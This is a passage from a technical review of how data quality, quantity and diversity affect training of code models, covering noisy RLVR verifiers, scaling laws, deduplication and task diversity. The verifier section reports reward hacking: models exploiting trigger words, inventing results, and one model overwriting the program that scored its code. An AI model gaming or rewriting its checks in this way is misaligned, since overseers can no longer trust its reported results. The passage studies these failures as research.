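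They then had GPT-5 Pro list the valid answers to each problem, used a program and another model to compare these with the supposedly wrong answers, and checked samples by hand. This removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems. In the final hand-checked sample of 100, they found no remaining errors by the comparison model.

Training on the truly wrong answers gave scores 8.5 to 10 points lower than training on clean ones. This was no better than rewarding the model just for putting its answer in a box. The drop grew steadily with the noise rate, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%. Five modified training algorithms, some designed for noisy rewards, did no better than plain GRPO when half the answers were wrong. The model trained on noisy answers also solved fewer problems than the untrained one when both had several attempts, so it had become more consistent but could solve a narrower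 range of problems.

Zhu and Kang then studied a programming task, translating questions into SQL database queries. One author proposed corrections to 600 training examples from BIRD, a widely used collection, and another verified them. They found errors in 372 of the 600 (62%). Across five models, training on the original examples gave 5–12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones.

An invented example shows how such an error acts on training:

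```sql
-- Question: How many customers placed an order in March?

-- Reference query (wrong: counts orders)
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders WHERE month = 3;

-- Correct query
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT customer_id) FROM orders WHERE month = 3;
```

If some customers ordered twice, a checker that compares the results rejects the correct query and rewards the wrong one every time. For this question FN is 1, so J is 1 − 1 − FP, which can't be above zero. J may still be positive on average over the dataset, just as a low overall noise rate in supervised data can hide inputs whose labels are always wrong. The model then gets good guidance on most questions and consistently bad guidance on the rest. Because its parameters are shared between questions, it can also learn to count orders on questions with correct references.

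### Errors the model can learn to trigger

A verifier's error does more damage if the model can trigger it reliably. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built such errors into a verifier for sums of decimal numbers, a task where they always knew the right answer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for up to 500 steps with a variant of GRPO.

Systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. A verifier that rejected every answer in English initially rejected almost everything. Qwen then learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to repeat English words in a way that confused the language detector. After that, both could learn arithmetic. Models can recover this way only if some correct answers can pass. If the verifier rejects every answer in a subject, the model gets no reward to learn from in that subject.

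Systematic false positives had worse effects. When the verifier accepted answers that were merely close, nearly every wrong answer passed by about step 50. Almost all rewards were then equal, and accuracy plateaued below what clean training reached. In terms of the mean-field result, FP rose towards 1 and J fell towards 0 during training.

One verifier accepted any output containing "Certainly", and another accepted any output containing "python". Gupta and Joshi, who reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors, report that models trained with these verifiers reached final accuracies of 64.3% and 0.6% respectively, compared with 85.6% for clean training. Models rewarded for "Certainly" opened with the word and then mostly did the sum correctly, while those rewarded for "python" wrote Python-like code that nobody ran and then made up a result.

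Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with a measure they call conditional advantage. They score the outputs with the perfect verifier, compute each output's advantage, and average the advantages of those that contain the trigger. A positive value means that outputs with the trigger tend to be better than others in their group. In tests with many three-token phrases, common phrases with a negative value led to collapse, and those with a positive value usually led to a plateau. Rare phrases with a negative value tended to disappear before the model could exploit them.

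This also explains why the verifier's initial error rate can be a poor guide to the outcome of training. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near-miss answers that the verifier accepted by allowing only those on one side of the true answer. The verifier made fewer mistakes, but the outcome was worse, apparently because the rewards pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

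When a perfect verifier was used once every 10 steps, the models improved later instead of plateauing, but preventing collapse required using it every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

Coding experiments have produced failures similar to those seen with decimal addition. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a small model, Phi-4-mini, could overwrite the program that evaluated its code. By the end, it did so in 99.9% of attempts and solved 1.2% of the problems. In another study where models could overwrite the test program, only two of eight learned to do so without having seen examples.

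### Training on tests that accept wrong programs

Ordinary unit tests fall between these cases. A wrong program that passes them will pass every time, but it is usually a real attempt to solve the task, and the same mistake may not pass the tests for another task. Zhang measured the effect in an experiment whose main comparison and success criterion were fixed in advance.

Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 MBPP tasks for 400 steps. Five runs used MBPP's original tests as the reward, and five used the much larger set of extra tests. Everything else was the same. The evaluation covered 292 other tasks from MBPP and HumanEval, always scored with the extra tests.

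The runs with the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training but scored 0.20 points lower on the evaluation tasks, with a 90% interval from 0.42 points higher to 0.74 lower. Zhang had decided beforehand that a loss below 1.5 points was acceptable, and the result met that standard. Results for two other small models, from DeepSeek and Meta, also met it.

The weak tests apparently rewarded mistakes that the models were already making. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests was 14.5% at the start of training and 15.2% at the end. Zhang could predict fairly well which tasks would have this problem by sampling 16 programs per task from the untrained model (a rank correlation of 0.80). On the task that produced the most persistent false positives, all 55 programs that the audit confirmed as wrong were different, so the model hadn't converged on one way to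 pass the weak tests.

Some updates favoured wrong code. In 11.9% of the groups where at least one program passed the original tests, every passing program failed the extra ones, and the update reinforced only those programs. But Zhang's audit confirmed only about half of the false positives as wrong, so the experiment compared two imperfect verifiers. The original tests gave more false positives, and the extra tests probably gave more false negatives. The evaluation used the same extra tests, which if anything should have favoured the models trained on them.

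The reassuring result has a narrow scope. Training improved the models by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on the MBPP evaluation tasks and 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval, so there was little improvement for bad rewards to undo. The data can't exclude a loss of 0.75 points, which would be a considerable share of that gain. The models were also small, at 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and training was short even when continued to 800 steps, during which the false positives again did not grow.

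Better tests seem to have helped a much larger model. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, trained Qwen3-32B on about 3,300 contest problems of moderate difficulty. They had a language model write nearly correct programs and then tests to break them, and kept a varied selection of those tests. The model scored 67.84% on LiveCodeBench after training with these tests, compared with 65.41% after training with the original ones. Adding a small reward for partly correct programs raised the score to 68.39%. These are single scores without intervals. The problems were also harder and the model larger, so it isn't clear why better tests mattered more here.

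### The dispute over random rewards

One set of results doesn't fit the mean-field account. Gupta and Joshi report that Rulin Shao and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B random rewards, for which J is 0, and its score on the MATH-500 benchmark still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with random rewards.

Shao and colleagues offered one of three competing explanations, which is that clipping can amplify whatever the model already tends to do. This model tends to reason in a code-like style that works well on mathematics. Plesner and colleagues showed algebraically that such an effect is at least possible, because with half the groups flipped, the clipped objective isn't neutral once probabilities leave the permitted range.

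Other researchers suspect that the test problems leaked into Qwen's training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a benchmark without leakage, only correct rewards gave stable gains. A third group calculated that the clipping effect is too small to explain the gains and attributes them to the strength of the model, having also seen them outside the Qwen family.

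Zhu and Kang found the opposite effect when they gave each problem a random answer, such as a whole number from 1 to 1,000. The trained model scored 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained one. This kind of answer key also has a J close to 0, since it rejects almost every answer, right or wrong. J alone is therefore not enough to distinguish random rewards that appear to help from those that do harm.

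The dispute concerns mathematics, but it also bears on the coding results. MBPP became public in 2021, well before the release of the Qwen3 models that Plesner and colleagues trained. If those models had already seen many of the problems, noisy rewards may have been enough to bring out solutions that the models could not have learned from those rewards.

### How far the findings fit together

Gupta and Joshi argue that most of the apparent contradictions disappear once one asks whether the model can find and reproduce the error. The error rate then matters mainly for the size of the loss. The main experiments compare as follows:

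| Error | Same at every encounter? | Can the model exploit it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips of whole groups (Plesner and colleagues) | no | no | average loss under 1 point up to 20% |
| Flips of single rewards (Rad and colleagues) | no | no | slower learning while J is positive |
| Wrong reference answers (Zhu and Kang) | yes | only by repeating its own mistakes | steady loss, up to about 10 points |
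| Weak unit tests (Zhang) | yes | not detectably in 400 steps | loss probably under 1 point |
| Acceptance of a trigger word (Egashira and colleagues) | yes | yes | plateau or collapse |

The training budget accounts for some of the remaining differences. Going by their published settings, Plesner and colleagues trained their models on each problem about 33 times. With 20% noise, the rewards for a typical problem were right about 26 times and reversed about 7 times, so the errors had ample opportunity to average out. Rad and colleagues' model was trained on each task only twice, and all the noisy runs ended with worse results than training without noise. Gupta and Joshi also cite experiments with a fixed budget, a KL penalty and no clipping, in which random flips lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points. With such a penalty, more training would not necessarily close the gap.

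The mean-field equation predicts that noisy training eventually catches up, but the coding runs that tested this ended too early to confirm or refute it. The equation also fails for some models. When 30% of questions had flipped rewards (J = 0.4), it predicted slower learning, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed.

Exploitability is harder to assess, because researchers usually recognise it only after a model has exploited a flaw. Weak unit tests and trigger words both let certain wrong outputs pass every time. Their effects probably differ because the same word works on every task, while each weak test misses different errors. But none of these experiments varied how many coding tasks a single exploit works on while holding the error rate constant. Conditional advantage might predict the outcome, but Egashira and colleagues tested it only on arithmetic, and calculating it requires a perfect verifier,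 which real projects lack. Gupta and Joshi note that the theory of random errors under GRPO has no counterpart for exploitable errors.

A verifier's error rates may also change as the model improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% from stronger ones. That verifier had no reference answers and was tested outside training, so they treat the same effect in test suites as a hypothesis. If it holds, Zhang's flat false-positive rate for small models would be a poor guide to the rate for large ones.

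The evidence comes from a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, few used models above 32 billion parameters, and most dealt with mathematics. Gupta and Joshi found audits of the tests that score coding agents, but no study that measured the effects of errors in those tests by training agents.

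## Dataset size: what more examples buy

Even if every label and reward is correct, each new example usually improves a model less than the one before. Researchers describe this pattern with scaling laws, formulas they fit to many small training runs and use to forecast larger ones.

### The data scaling law

For a model of fixed size, the usual law is

L(D) = E + B/D^β.

L is the average loss per token on held-out data, so lower is better. D is the number of training tokens. E is a floor that more data can't lower, partly because a model of that size can't represent every pattern and partly because some tokens are unpredictable, such as whether a loop variable is named `i` or `item`. The rest, B/D^β, is the reducible loss. B sets its size and β sets how fast it shrinks as D grows.

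If β is 0.3, doubling the data cuts the reducible loss by about 19% (a factor of 2^−0.3, or 0.81). Halving the reducible loss takes about ten times as much data (2^(1/0.3)), and halving it again takes another tenfold increase.

Real code gives nearly the same exponent. Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, fitted this formula, where N is the number of parameters:

L(N, D) = 0.2193 + 534.374/N^0.4853 + 76.0743/D^0.2983.

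For a model with a billion parameters, the first two terms add up to 0.242, which plays the part of E.

| Training tokens | Reducible loss | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 0.079 | 0.321 |
| 20 billion | 0.064 | 0.307 |
| 100 billion | 0.040 | 0.282 |

The second 10 billion tokens lower the loss by 0.015, and the next 80 billion lower it by another 0.025, which is about a fifth as much per token.

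The forecast depends mainly on the new data resembling the old. Luo and colleagues ensured this by shuffling their corpus once and taking increasingly long stretches from the start, so that every training set had the same mix. Companies rarely grow a corpus that way. If a company has only text-handling functions and doubles their number, the loss on text handling should keep falling roughly as forecast, but the loss on database queries may hardly move. The law also assumes that the share of wrong labels stays the same, though some newer laws add a term for data quality. As Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, it also assumes that the model sees each token only once.

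Loss averages over all tokens, including the many brackets and keywords that any model gets right. A forecast of loss therefore doesn't directly predict pass@1, the share of programs that pass their tests.

### How many tokens code needs

A common rule for ordinary text, from the Chinchilla study (Hoffmann et al., 2022), is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. Luo et al. tested whether this rule suits code by training three models with the same amount of computation but different ratios of data to model size.

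| Tokens per parameter | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.37 billion | 127 billion | 0.2568 |
| 150 | 2.27 billion | 341 billion | 0.2538 |
| 424 | 1.34 billion | 567 billion | 0.2585 |

The model with 150 tokens per parameter did best, although it was only about a third the size of the first. But its advantage over the first was little more than 1%, each setting had only one run, and the best of the fitted laws was also off by about 1% on the other two results. The experiment is decent evidence that code needs considerably more than 20 tokens per parameter, but it doesn't establish the best ratio, which Luo and colleagues expect to rise with the computing budget.

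Their explanation is that code is repetitive. A model soon learns the common patterns, and after that it has to train on a lot more code to encounter a new kind of application. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

The value of E is even less certain than the best ratio. Luo and colleagues also fitted a more flexible law, in which larger models learn faster from the same data. It fitted their 117 runs slightly better, with an average error of 0.82% instead of 1.03%. Its floor is zero, so none of the remaining loss is permanent, whereas the simpler law's floor of 0.2193 makes most of it permanent. Since both laws describe the measured range well, E is best treated as a fitted parameter, not a property of code.

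Luo and colleagues tested whether ordinary text can make up for scarce code by repeating all 117 runs with 30% text and again with 70%. Their fitted curves suggest that some text helps very small models that have little code to learn from. But the benefit is clearest at 32 million parameters, which is an extrapolation, because the smallest model they trained had 200 million. At 940 million parameters, well within the tested range, pure code was better at every ratio, even though the mixtures contained as many code tokens, plus the text.

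The benefit of more data also depends on the programming language. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in a different paper also called *Scaling Laws for Code*, trained 60 models on each of seven languages. Python had the largest exponents for both data and model size, and Rust had notably smaller ones, so adding Python data keeps reducing loss for longer. The loss floor was lowest for C#, followed by Java and Rust, then Go, TypeScript, JavaScript and Python. Yang and colleagues attribute the lower floors to strict type systems and uniform conventions, which make the next token easier to predict. A lower floor doesn't mean that models write correct C# more often than correct Python, because a language that requires a lot of boilerplate will have a low average loss even if the few tokens that decide whether a program works are just as hard to predict.

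### Exact and near duplicates

Dataset size, the D in a scaling law, should count new data. The raw size of a code corpus can greatly overestimate this because programmers copy files between projects and GitHub users copy entire projects.

Exact duplicates are easy to find because identical files have identical hashes (short fingerprints computed from their contents). Near duplicates have small differences, such as a different date, comment or variable name, which change the hash completely. MinHash, the usual tool for finding them, breaks each file into short overlapping pieces and keeps a small sample of the pieces, chosen so that comparing two files' samples gives an estimate of how many pieces the files share.

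Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *OpenCoder*, applied both methods to 1,364 billion tokens of Python. When they compared whole repositories and removed the duplicates, 99.5 billion tokens were left. When they compared individual files, only 32.7 billion were left. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for one pass over each version:

| Duplicates removed by | Tokens left | HumanEval | MBPP |
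|---|---|---|---|
| Repository | 99.5 billion | 17.0% | 13.6% |
| File | 32.7 billion | 18.9% | 19.4% |

The model trained on a third of the tokens scored higher on both benchmarks. The HumanEval difference is only three problems, but the MBPP difference is stronger evidence. In the larger version of the corpus, 52% of the tokens were in files with an exact copy elsewhere.

Duplicate files do harm as well as waste training time. One likely reason is that some files are copied far more often than others. A popular file may occur hundreds of times and an unusual one once, so the model spends much of its training on a few files.

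### Repeated passes over the same data

Developers also repeat data on purpose. OpenCoder's larger model, which has 8 billion parameters, trained on 2.5 trillion tokens. Its main corpus contains only 960 billion, so the model must have trained on most of them two or three times. A complete pass over the data is called an epoch.

The first systematic law for this came from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained about 400 models on web text and found that up to four passes were almost as good as the same amount of fresh data. For example, a model with 8.7 billion parameters that went through 44 billion tokens four times ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that saw 178 billion tokens once. They replaced D with an effective size,

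D′ = U × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−(R − 1)/15))],

where U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes and 15 is a constant they fitted.

| Passes | Effective size, as a multiple of U |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 14.9 |
| no limit | 16 |

This formula lets the benefit of extra passes fall to zero, but it doesn't account for the harm they can do in practice. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this harm in their own runs with 44 passes, where the loss began to rise partway through. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports the same effect for both pretraining and fine-tuning data.

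Lovelace and colleagues therefore went back to the original law, counted repeated tokens as if they were fresh, and added a penalty for overfitting. Its simplest version is

P × (R − 1) × N/U,

where P is a fitted constant. The penalty grows with every extra pass, and it grows faster for a large model with little data. To test a more flexible version, they took 500 million unique tokens and a fixed computing budget and trained the model that each law recommended. The Chinchilla law chose 700 million parameters and ten passes, Muennighoff and colleagues' law chose 950 million and seven, and the new law chose 2.2 billion and three. The new law's choice had the lowest perplexity (another measure of prediction error) at 17.7, compared with 20.4 and 19.3. Strong weight decay, a setting that keeps the parameters small, reduced the constant P by about 70%, so the number of useful passes depends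 on how one trains as well as on the data.

*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) found that almost the same quantity, (R − 1) × N/U, explains why earlier studies seemed to disagree about larger models. With a billion unique tokens, the best number of passes over the data fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. When the unique data grew in step with the model, it hardly changed. Throughout, a second pass was worth 87% to 102% as much as the same amount of fresh data. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) similarly found that, with a 300-million-parameter model, repetition stayed useful for longer when there was more unique data.

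Most of this work used web text, and models seem to tolerate less repetition of code. With 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, Chai and Xiong's models did best after about four passes over web text but only 2.5 to 3.1 over GitHub code. After twelve passes, the web models were still better than after one, but the GitHub models were clearly worse. Chai and Xiong link this to how predictable code is, since repetition did the most harm on the most predictable of their seven sources. They trained without weight decay, so their numbers probably understate how much repetition models can tolerate.

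Code therefore seems to need more data per parameter and to gain less from reusing it. This hardly matters for a model with plenty of data. If Chai and Xiong's formula for web text holds at OpenCoder's scale, which is far beyond their experiments, repetition would add about 0.0002 bits per byte to the loss of an 8-billion-parameter model trained for 2.6 passes over 960 billion tokens. It would add about 0.07, over 300 times as much, for a billion-parameter model trained for four passes over a billion tokens.

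Training on each portion of the data several times in a row, instead of cycling through the whole dataset, raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte.

Adding data from another programming language can help more than repeating the data already used. Yang and colleagues compared training twice on 64 billion tokens of one language with training once on those tokens plus 64 billion tokens of another. For six of the seven languages, adding any of the others worked better than repetition. For Python, only adding Java helped, and the other five languages made results slightly worse. The gains were mostly below 6%, except for Java, where they ranged from 6% to 21%. Since even quite different languages helped Java that much, the Java run with repeated data may simply have gone badly.

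### "Textbooks Are All You Need"

Results from a small model, phi-1, seemed to show that code models didn't need so much data. In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model on fewer than 7 billion tokens, and it solved 50.6% of HumanEval. StarCoder, which has 15.5 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, solved 33.6%.

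Phi-1's training data included about 6 billion tokens of existing code and web pages that a filter had selected for educational value. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 generated the rest, which consisted of just under a billion tokens of Python textbooks and 180 million tokens of short exercises with solutions. Phi-1 was trained on the filtered code and textbooks for about eight passes, and then on the exercises.

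Part of the gain came from choosing better data. A version with 350 million parameters, trained on unfiltered code, levelled off at 12.2% on HumanEval even after 200 billion tokens. Filtered code raised the score to 17.7% with less than half as much training, and adding the textbooks raised it to 20.1%. The exercises improved the full-sized model's score much more, from 29% to 50.6%.

HumanEval consists of short Python exercises too, so Gunasekar and colleagues checked how much the score depended on the resemblance. They divided the 164 problems according to whether the training exercises included a close match:

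| HumanEval problems | phi-1 | phi-1 retrained without the close matches | StarCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 with a close match | 81.7% | 74.6% | 57.7% |
| 93 without | 26.9% | 32.3% | 29.0% |

Copying can't be the main explanation, because phi-1 still scored 50.6% overall without the close matches. Even with 40% of the exercises removed, it scored 45.1%, compared with 41.5% for StarCoder with a better prompt. But phi-1's whole advantage over this version of StarCoder was on problems of the kind that the exercises covered. On 50 deliberately unusual problems, graded by GPT-4, phi-1 scored 52% and StarCoder 51%. Gunasekar and colleagues take the unchanged ranking as confirmation, but phi-1's lead had shrunk from 17 points to one.

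Matching a model twelve times its size was still an achievement. But the figure of 7 billion tokens excludes the data used to train GPT-3.5, which wrote the textbooks and exercises, and GPT-4, which labelled the examples for training the filter. GPT-3.5 scored 47% on HumanEval, so phi-1 roughly matched its teacher on that kind of task. It performed poorly with less common libraries and when requests contained grammatical mistakes. The result is better described as evidence that a small dataset can transfer a narrow skill from a model that already has it.

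Small fine-tuning sets similarly depend on pretraining. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their 1.5-billion-parameter model in two stages, first on 4 million broad examples and then on 367,000 examples focused on code.

| Fine-tuning data | HumanEval | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| 4 million broad examples | 52.4% | 22.1% |
| 367,000 code examples | 69.1% | 32.6% |
| Broad, then code | 72.5% | 34.6% |
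| Both, mixed together | 55.5% | 23.9% |

The smaller set was far more useful, and most of the benefit disappeared when it was mixed into the larger one. But the model had already been trained on 2 trillion tokens, and stronger models had written many of the 367,000 examples. The experiment is therefore not evidence that 367,000 examples could teach an untrained model to program.

Repetition also works differently during fine-tuning. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that repeating the examples substantially improved the performance of models fine-tuned on long written-out reasoning. A few examples seen often may be enough if fine-tuning mainly brings out abilities the model already has.

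### What size means in reinforcement learning

In RLVR the model writes its own programs, so even a small set of problems can produce an unlimited number of them. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, count the sampled outputs as

C = B × n × M,

where B is the number of problems in each update, n the number of attempts at each problem and M the number of updates. (This B has nothing to do with the one in the scaling law.) With 128 problems per update, 16 attempts and 1,000 updates, the model writes about 2 million programs. If the dataset has 25,000 problems, the model meets each one about five times.

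Collections of distinct coding problems are tiny compared with a pretraining corpus. DeepCoder, a widely used collection, has 24,269 problems, according to *Vector Policy Optimization* (2026), and two thirds of them come from a single source. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* lists two other sets, with about 12,000 and 3,100 problems.

Not all of these problems are useful to a given model, because GRPO needs both passes and failures in a group. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that n attempts include both a pass and a failure is

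1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance of solving the problem | Mixed results, 8 attempts | Mixed results, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 47% |
| 50% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 95% | 34% | 96% |

More attempts per problem can therefore partly substitute for more problems, by making very hard and very easy ones usable. In experiments on mathematics problems, Cheng and colleagues found that the best number of attempts per problem rose with the computing budget and then levelled off. In one series, 2,048 attempts per problem were no better than 512. They argue that this levelling off is expected when the model and the problems stay the same.

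Moderate reuse of problems seems to do little harm. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), also on mathematics, found that the total amount of training mattered more than how many of the problems were unique. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that training on just one problem could match training on thousands. One problem can't contain that much mathematics, and the paper concludes that the ability was already in the model.

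In code, a small experiment in *DRIVE* (2025) suggests that training on other problems can help a model learn a given one. A model trained on four contest problems improved on one of them from 12% to 36.7%, and it learned that problem more slowly when trained on it alone. The model stayed at 12.5% on another of the four throughout.

*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of dataset size in code. Qwen3-8B was trained on either 25,000 or 81,000 real coding problems, with three runs of each. Both versions stopped improving early, and the larger set brought no proportional gain. The model's attempts became less varied during training, which leaves less to learn from regardless of the number of problems.

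Sancaktar and colleagues then added 20,000 synthetic problems to the 25,000 real ones without training for longer, so the model trained on each problem fewer times. On most of the coding measures, training on these 45,000 problems worked better than training on the 81,000 real ones. Synthetic problems based on random open-source code worked better than variations on the real problems, even at the same difficulty, probably because they were more varied. *CodeScaler* also combined about 24,000 real problems with 20,000 synthetic ones and raised the same model's average score by 14.6 points, but that gain is relative to the untrained model, so the effect of the extra problems is unknown.

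## Diversity: how many kinds of task the data cover

Sancaktar and colleagues' model learned more from 45,000 mixed problems than from 81,000 real ones, so the content of the problems apparently matters as well as their number. Diversity depends on how many kinds of task a corpus covers, how different they are and how evenly they are represented, and a corpus that has any two of these qualities can still be narrow.

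### Number, distance and balance

Four hypothetical corpora each contain 100 examples. Similarity runs from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), and for simplicity all examples of the same kind count as identical.

| Corpus | Kinds of task | Similarity between kinds | Share of largest kind | Average distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting a customer table by 100 different columns | 100 | 0.9 | 1% | 0.10 | 2.2 |
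| 50 sorting functions and 50 web-page templates | 2 | 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 91 sorting functions and one example each of nine unrelated tasks | 10 | 0 | 91% | 0.17 | 1.6 |
| Ten examples each of ten unrelated tasks | 10 | 0 | 10% | 0.90 | 10 |

The first corpus covers many kinds of task in equal numbers, but the kinds are nearly identical. The web-page corpus covers only two kinds, which are very different from each other. The third corpus covers ten unrelated kinds but has hardly any examples of nine of them.

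The last two columns show common ways to express diversity as a single number. Both start from embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes for each example so that similar examples get similar lists. The average distance is the mean of 1 minus the similarity, over pairs of examples drawn at random. The Vendi score puts all the similarities among n examples into an n-by-n table, divides it by n, and finds the table's eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on, which add up to 1 and measure how much of the variation lies in each independent direction. The score is

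Vendi = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ log λᵢ).

The score can be read as an effective number of kinds. Ten unrelated kinds of equal size give ten eigenvalues of 0.1 and a score of 10, and 100 copies of one example give a score of 1. A developer can't tell from a low score what data to collect. The first three corpora all score about 2, but the first needs new subjects, the second more kinds, and the third more examples of its rare kinds.

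Code causes further trouble for both measures, because small differences in text can change what a program does:

```python
return [p for p in prices if p > limit]
return [p for p in prices if p >= limit]
```

These lines would get almost the same embedding, but they give different results whenever a price equals the limit. Conversely, a call to `sorted` and a 30-line merge sort look unrelated but do the same job. The measures also don't reflect correctness, so attaching descriptions to random functions could even raise the score. They don't reflect what users will ask for either, and coverage depends on that.

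### Estimating what the data have missed

The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives a rough figure for coverage without a list of the missing kinds. If N examples contain N₁ patterns that occur exactly once, then

share of new cases with an unseen pattern ≈ N₁ / N.

If 1,200 patterns occur once each in a corpus of 10,000 pairs, the estimate is 0.12, so about 12% of new pairs should have a pattern that the corpus lacks. If one pair is removed from the corpus, its pattern will be missing from the other 9,999 in exactly 1,200 of the 10,000 possible cases. A new pair from the same source is in almost the same position as the removed pair, since it is compared with 10,000 pairs instead of 9,999.

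The estimate depends on what counts as a pattern, since "sorts a list" will recur far more often than "sorts a list of dates, newest first". Duplicates can also distort the estimate. If every file is copied once, no pattern occurs only once, so the estimate drops to zero even though the corpus contains nothing new.

Above all, the new cases must come from the same source as the data. The invented corpus of 100,000 text-handling pairs described earlier could have an estimate near zero even if four fifths of the company's work lay outside the corpus. Gaps can be serious even within one source. ReAssert's test sets, for example, contained assertions that resembled nothing in the same project's training data.

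The 2021 paper that introduced CodeNet, a collection of nearly 14 million programs from two programming-contest sites, illustrates the difference between new cases from the same source and new cases from elsewhere. It compares networks of the same kind trained on two sets of C++ programs to recognise which programs solve the same problem. One set, taken from CodeNet, had 1,000 problems with 500 programs each. The other, from Google's Code Jam contest, had 297 problems and about 280,000 programs, half of them for just 20 problems.

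The network trained on Code Jam scored about 10% higher on validation data from its own collection. On a third collection, from a teaching site, it scored about 12% lower than the network trained on CodeNet. Choosing a dataset by validation score alone would therefore have favoured Code Jam, even though the network trained on it generalised less well to the third collection.

The CodeNet team blamed the Code Jam set's imbalance and its unremoved duplicates. The imbalance is large. If the problems were all unrelated, the Code Jam set would have an effective number of problems of at most about 149, compared with 1,000 for the CodeNet set. But the CodeNet set also had more problems and more programs, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered most. It also tested recognising programs, which is easier than writing them.

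### Combining known parts

A model may still manage an unseen kind of task if it has learned the task's parts separately. Suppose each of a company's scripts reads one of 20 file formats, does one of 20 calculations and writes one of 20 kinds of report. That makes 8,000 combinations but only 60 parts. A corpus of 1,000 different combinations covers only an eighth of them, but if it is balanced, each part appears in about 50 examples. A model that has learned the parts could write the other 7,000 scripts.

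Whether a model learns two steps separately depends on how the training data combine them. If every script that reads a spreadsheet also computes an average, nothing in the data distinguishes the two steps. The corpus also needs scripts that do other calculations on spreadsheets and scripts that compute averages from other kinds of file.

Coding agents provide some evidence that parts of a task transfer to other tasks. Xie and colleagues found that about 70% of agents' actions across several tasks were reasoning, exploring the repository or writing code. The agents also used much the same commands to explore the repository whether they were fixing issues or writing tests. This overlap may explain why the four artificial exercises improved performance on real tasks the model had not trained on.

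Exercises transferred poorly to issue-fixing when they left out part of that work. In one exercise, the agent had to find a function and write a comment beside it. When Xie and colleagues had the agent put its plan in a message instead of editing the file, performance on issue-fixing collapsed. Contest problems placed inside a dummy repository also transferred poorly, probably because the agent had nothing to search for. The team ran these checks on only 50 of the easier SWE-bench tasks.

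### The string-rewriting experiments

The clearest evidence on the number of task kinds comes from a fully controlled artificial task. In *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) gave a model a replacement rule and a string of letters, and the model had to apply the rule to the first match. With the rule `iss → art`, for example, `mississippi` becomes `martissippi`. Chains of such replacements can carry out any computation, although the model had to perform only one at a time.

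In one experiment, researchers trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on a million examples each and tested them on 100,000 examples with rules that were not in the training data. Because the total stayed fixed, more rules meant fewer examples of each. The models began to generalise abruptly at around 400 rules. Those trained on fewer than 300 never generalised, even with more than 3,000 examples per rule, while those trained on 1,000 or more always did, even when they saw each rule only a handful of times.

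In a harder version, some rules didn't match the string, and the model had to return it unchanged. Models trained on too few rules returned every string unchanged. Models trained on more than about 400 rules learned both to check whether a rule applied and to apply it.

Next the researchers made a few rules very common and most of them rare. This hardly affected accuracy when there were 10,000 rules or more. With 1,000, accuracy fell steeply once the distribution became very uneven. They suggest that the rarest rules appeared too seldom to have much effect, so the model was in effect training on fewer than the 500 or so it needed. Imbalance therefore does the most harm when a dataset has barely enough kinds of task.

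To study distance, they restricted the patterns that rules could contain. Some models saw only repeated letters (`aaabbbccc`), some only repeated groups (`abcabc`) and some only mirrored groups (`abccba`). Each could apply new rules with its own pattern and the same amount of repetition, but scored zero on rules with less repetition, even after training on thousands of rules. Mixing the first two patterns didn't help. Mixing all three did, and with 5,000 rules the models reached high accuracy even on unrestricted rules. With 500 rules they failed, so the variety helped only when there were enough rules.

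The variety of the input strings also mattered. The next table shows accuracy on new rules when the text to be replaced occurred from 1 to 20 times in the test strings.

| Occurrences in training strings | 2,000 rules | 1,000 rules | 500 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 41% | 0% |
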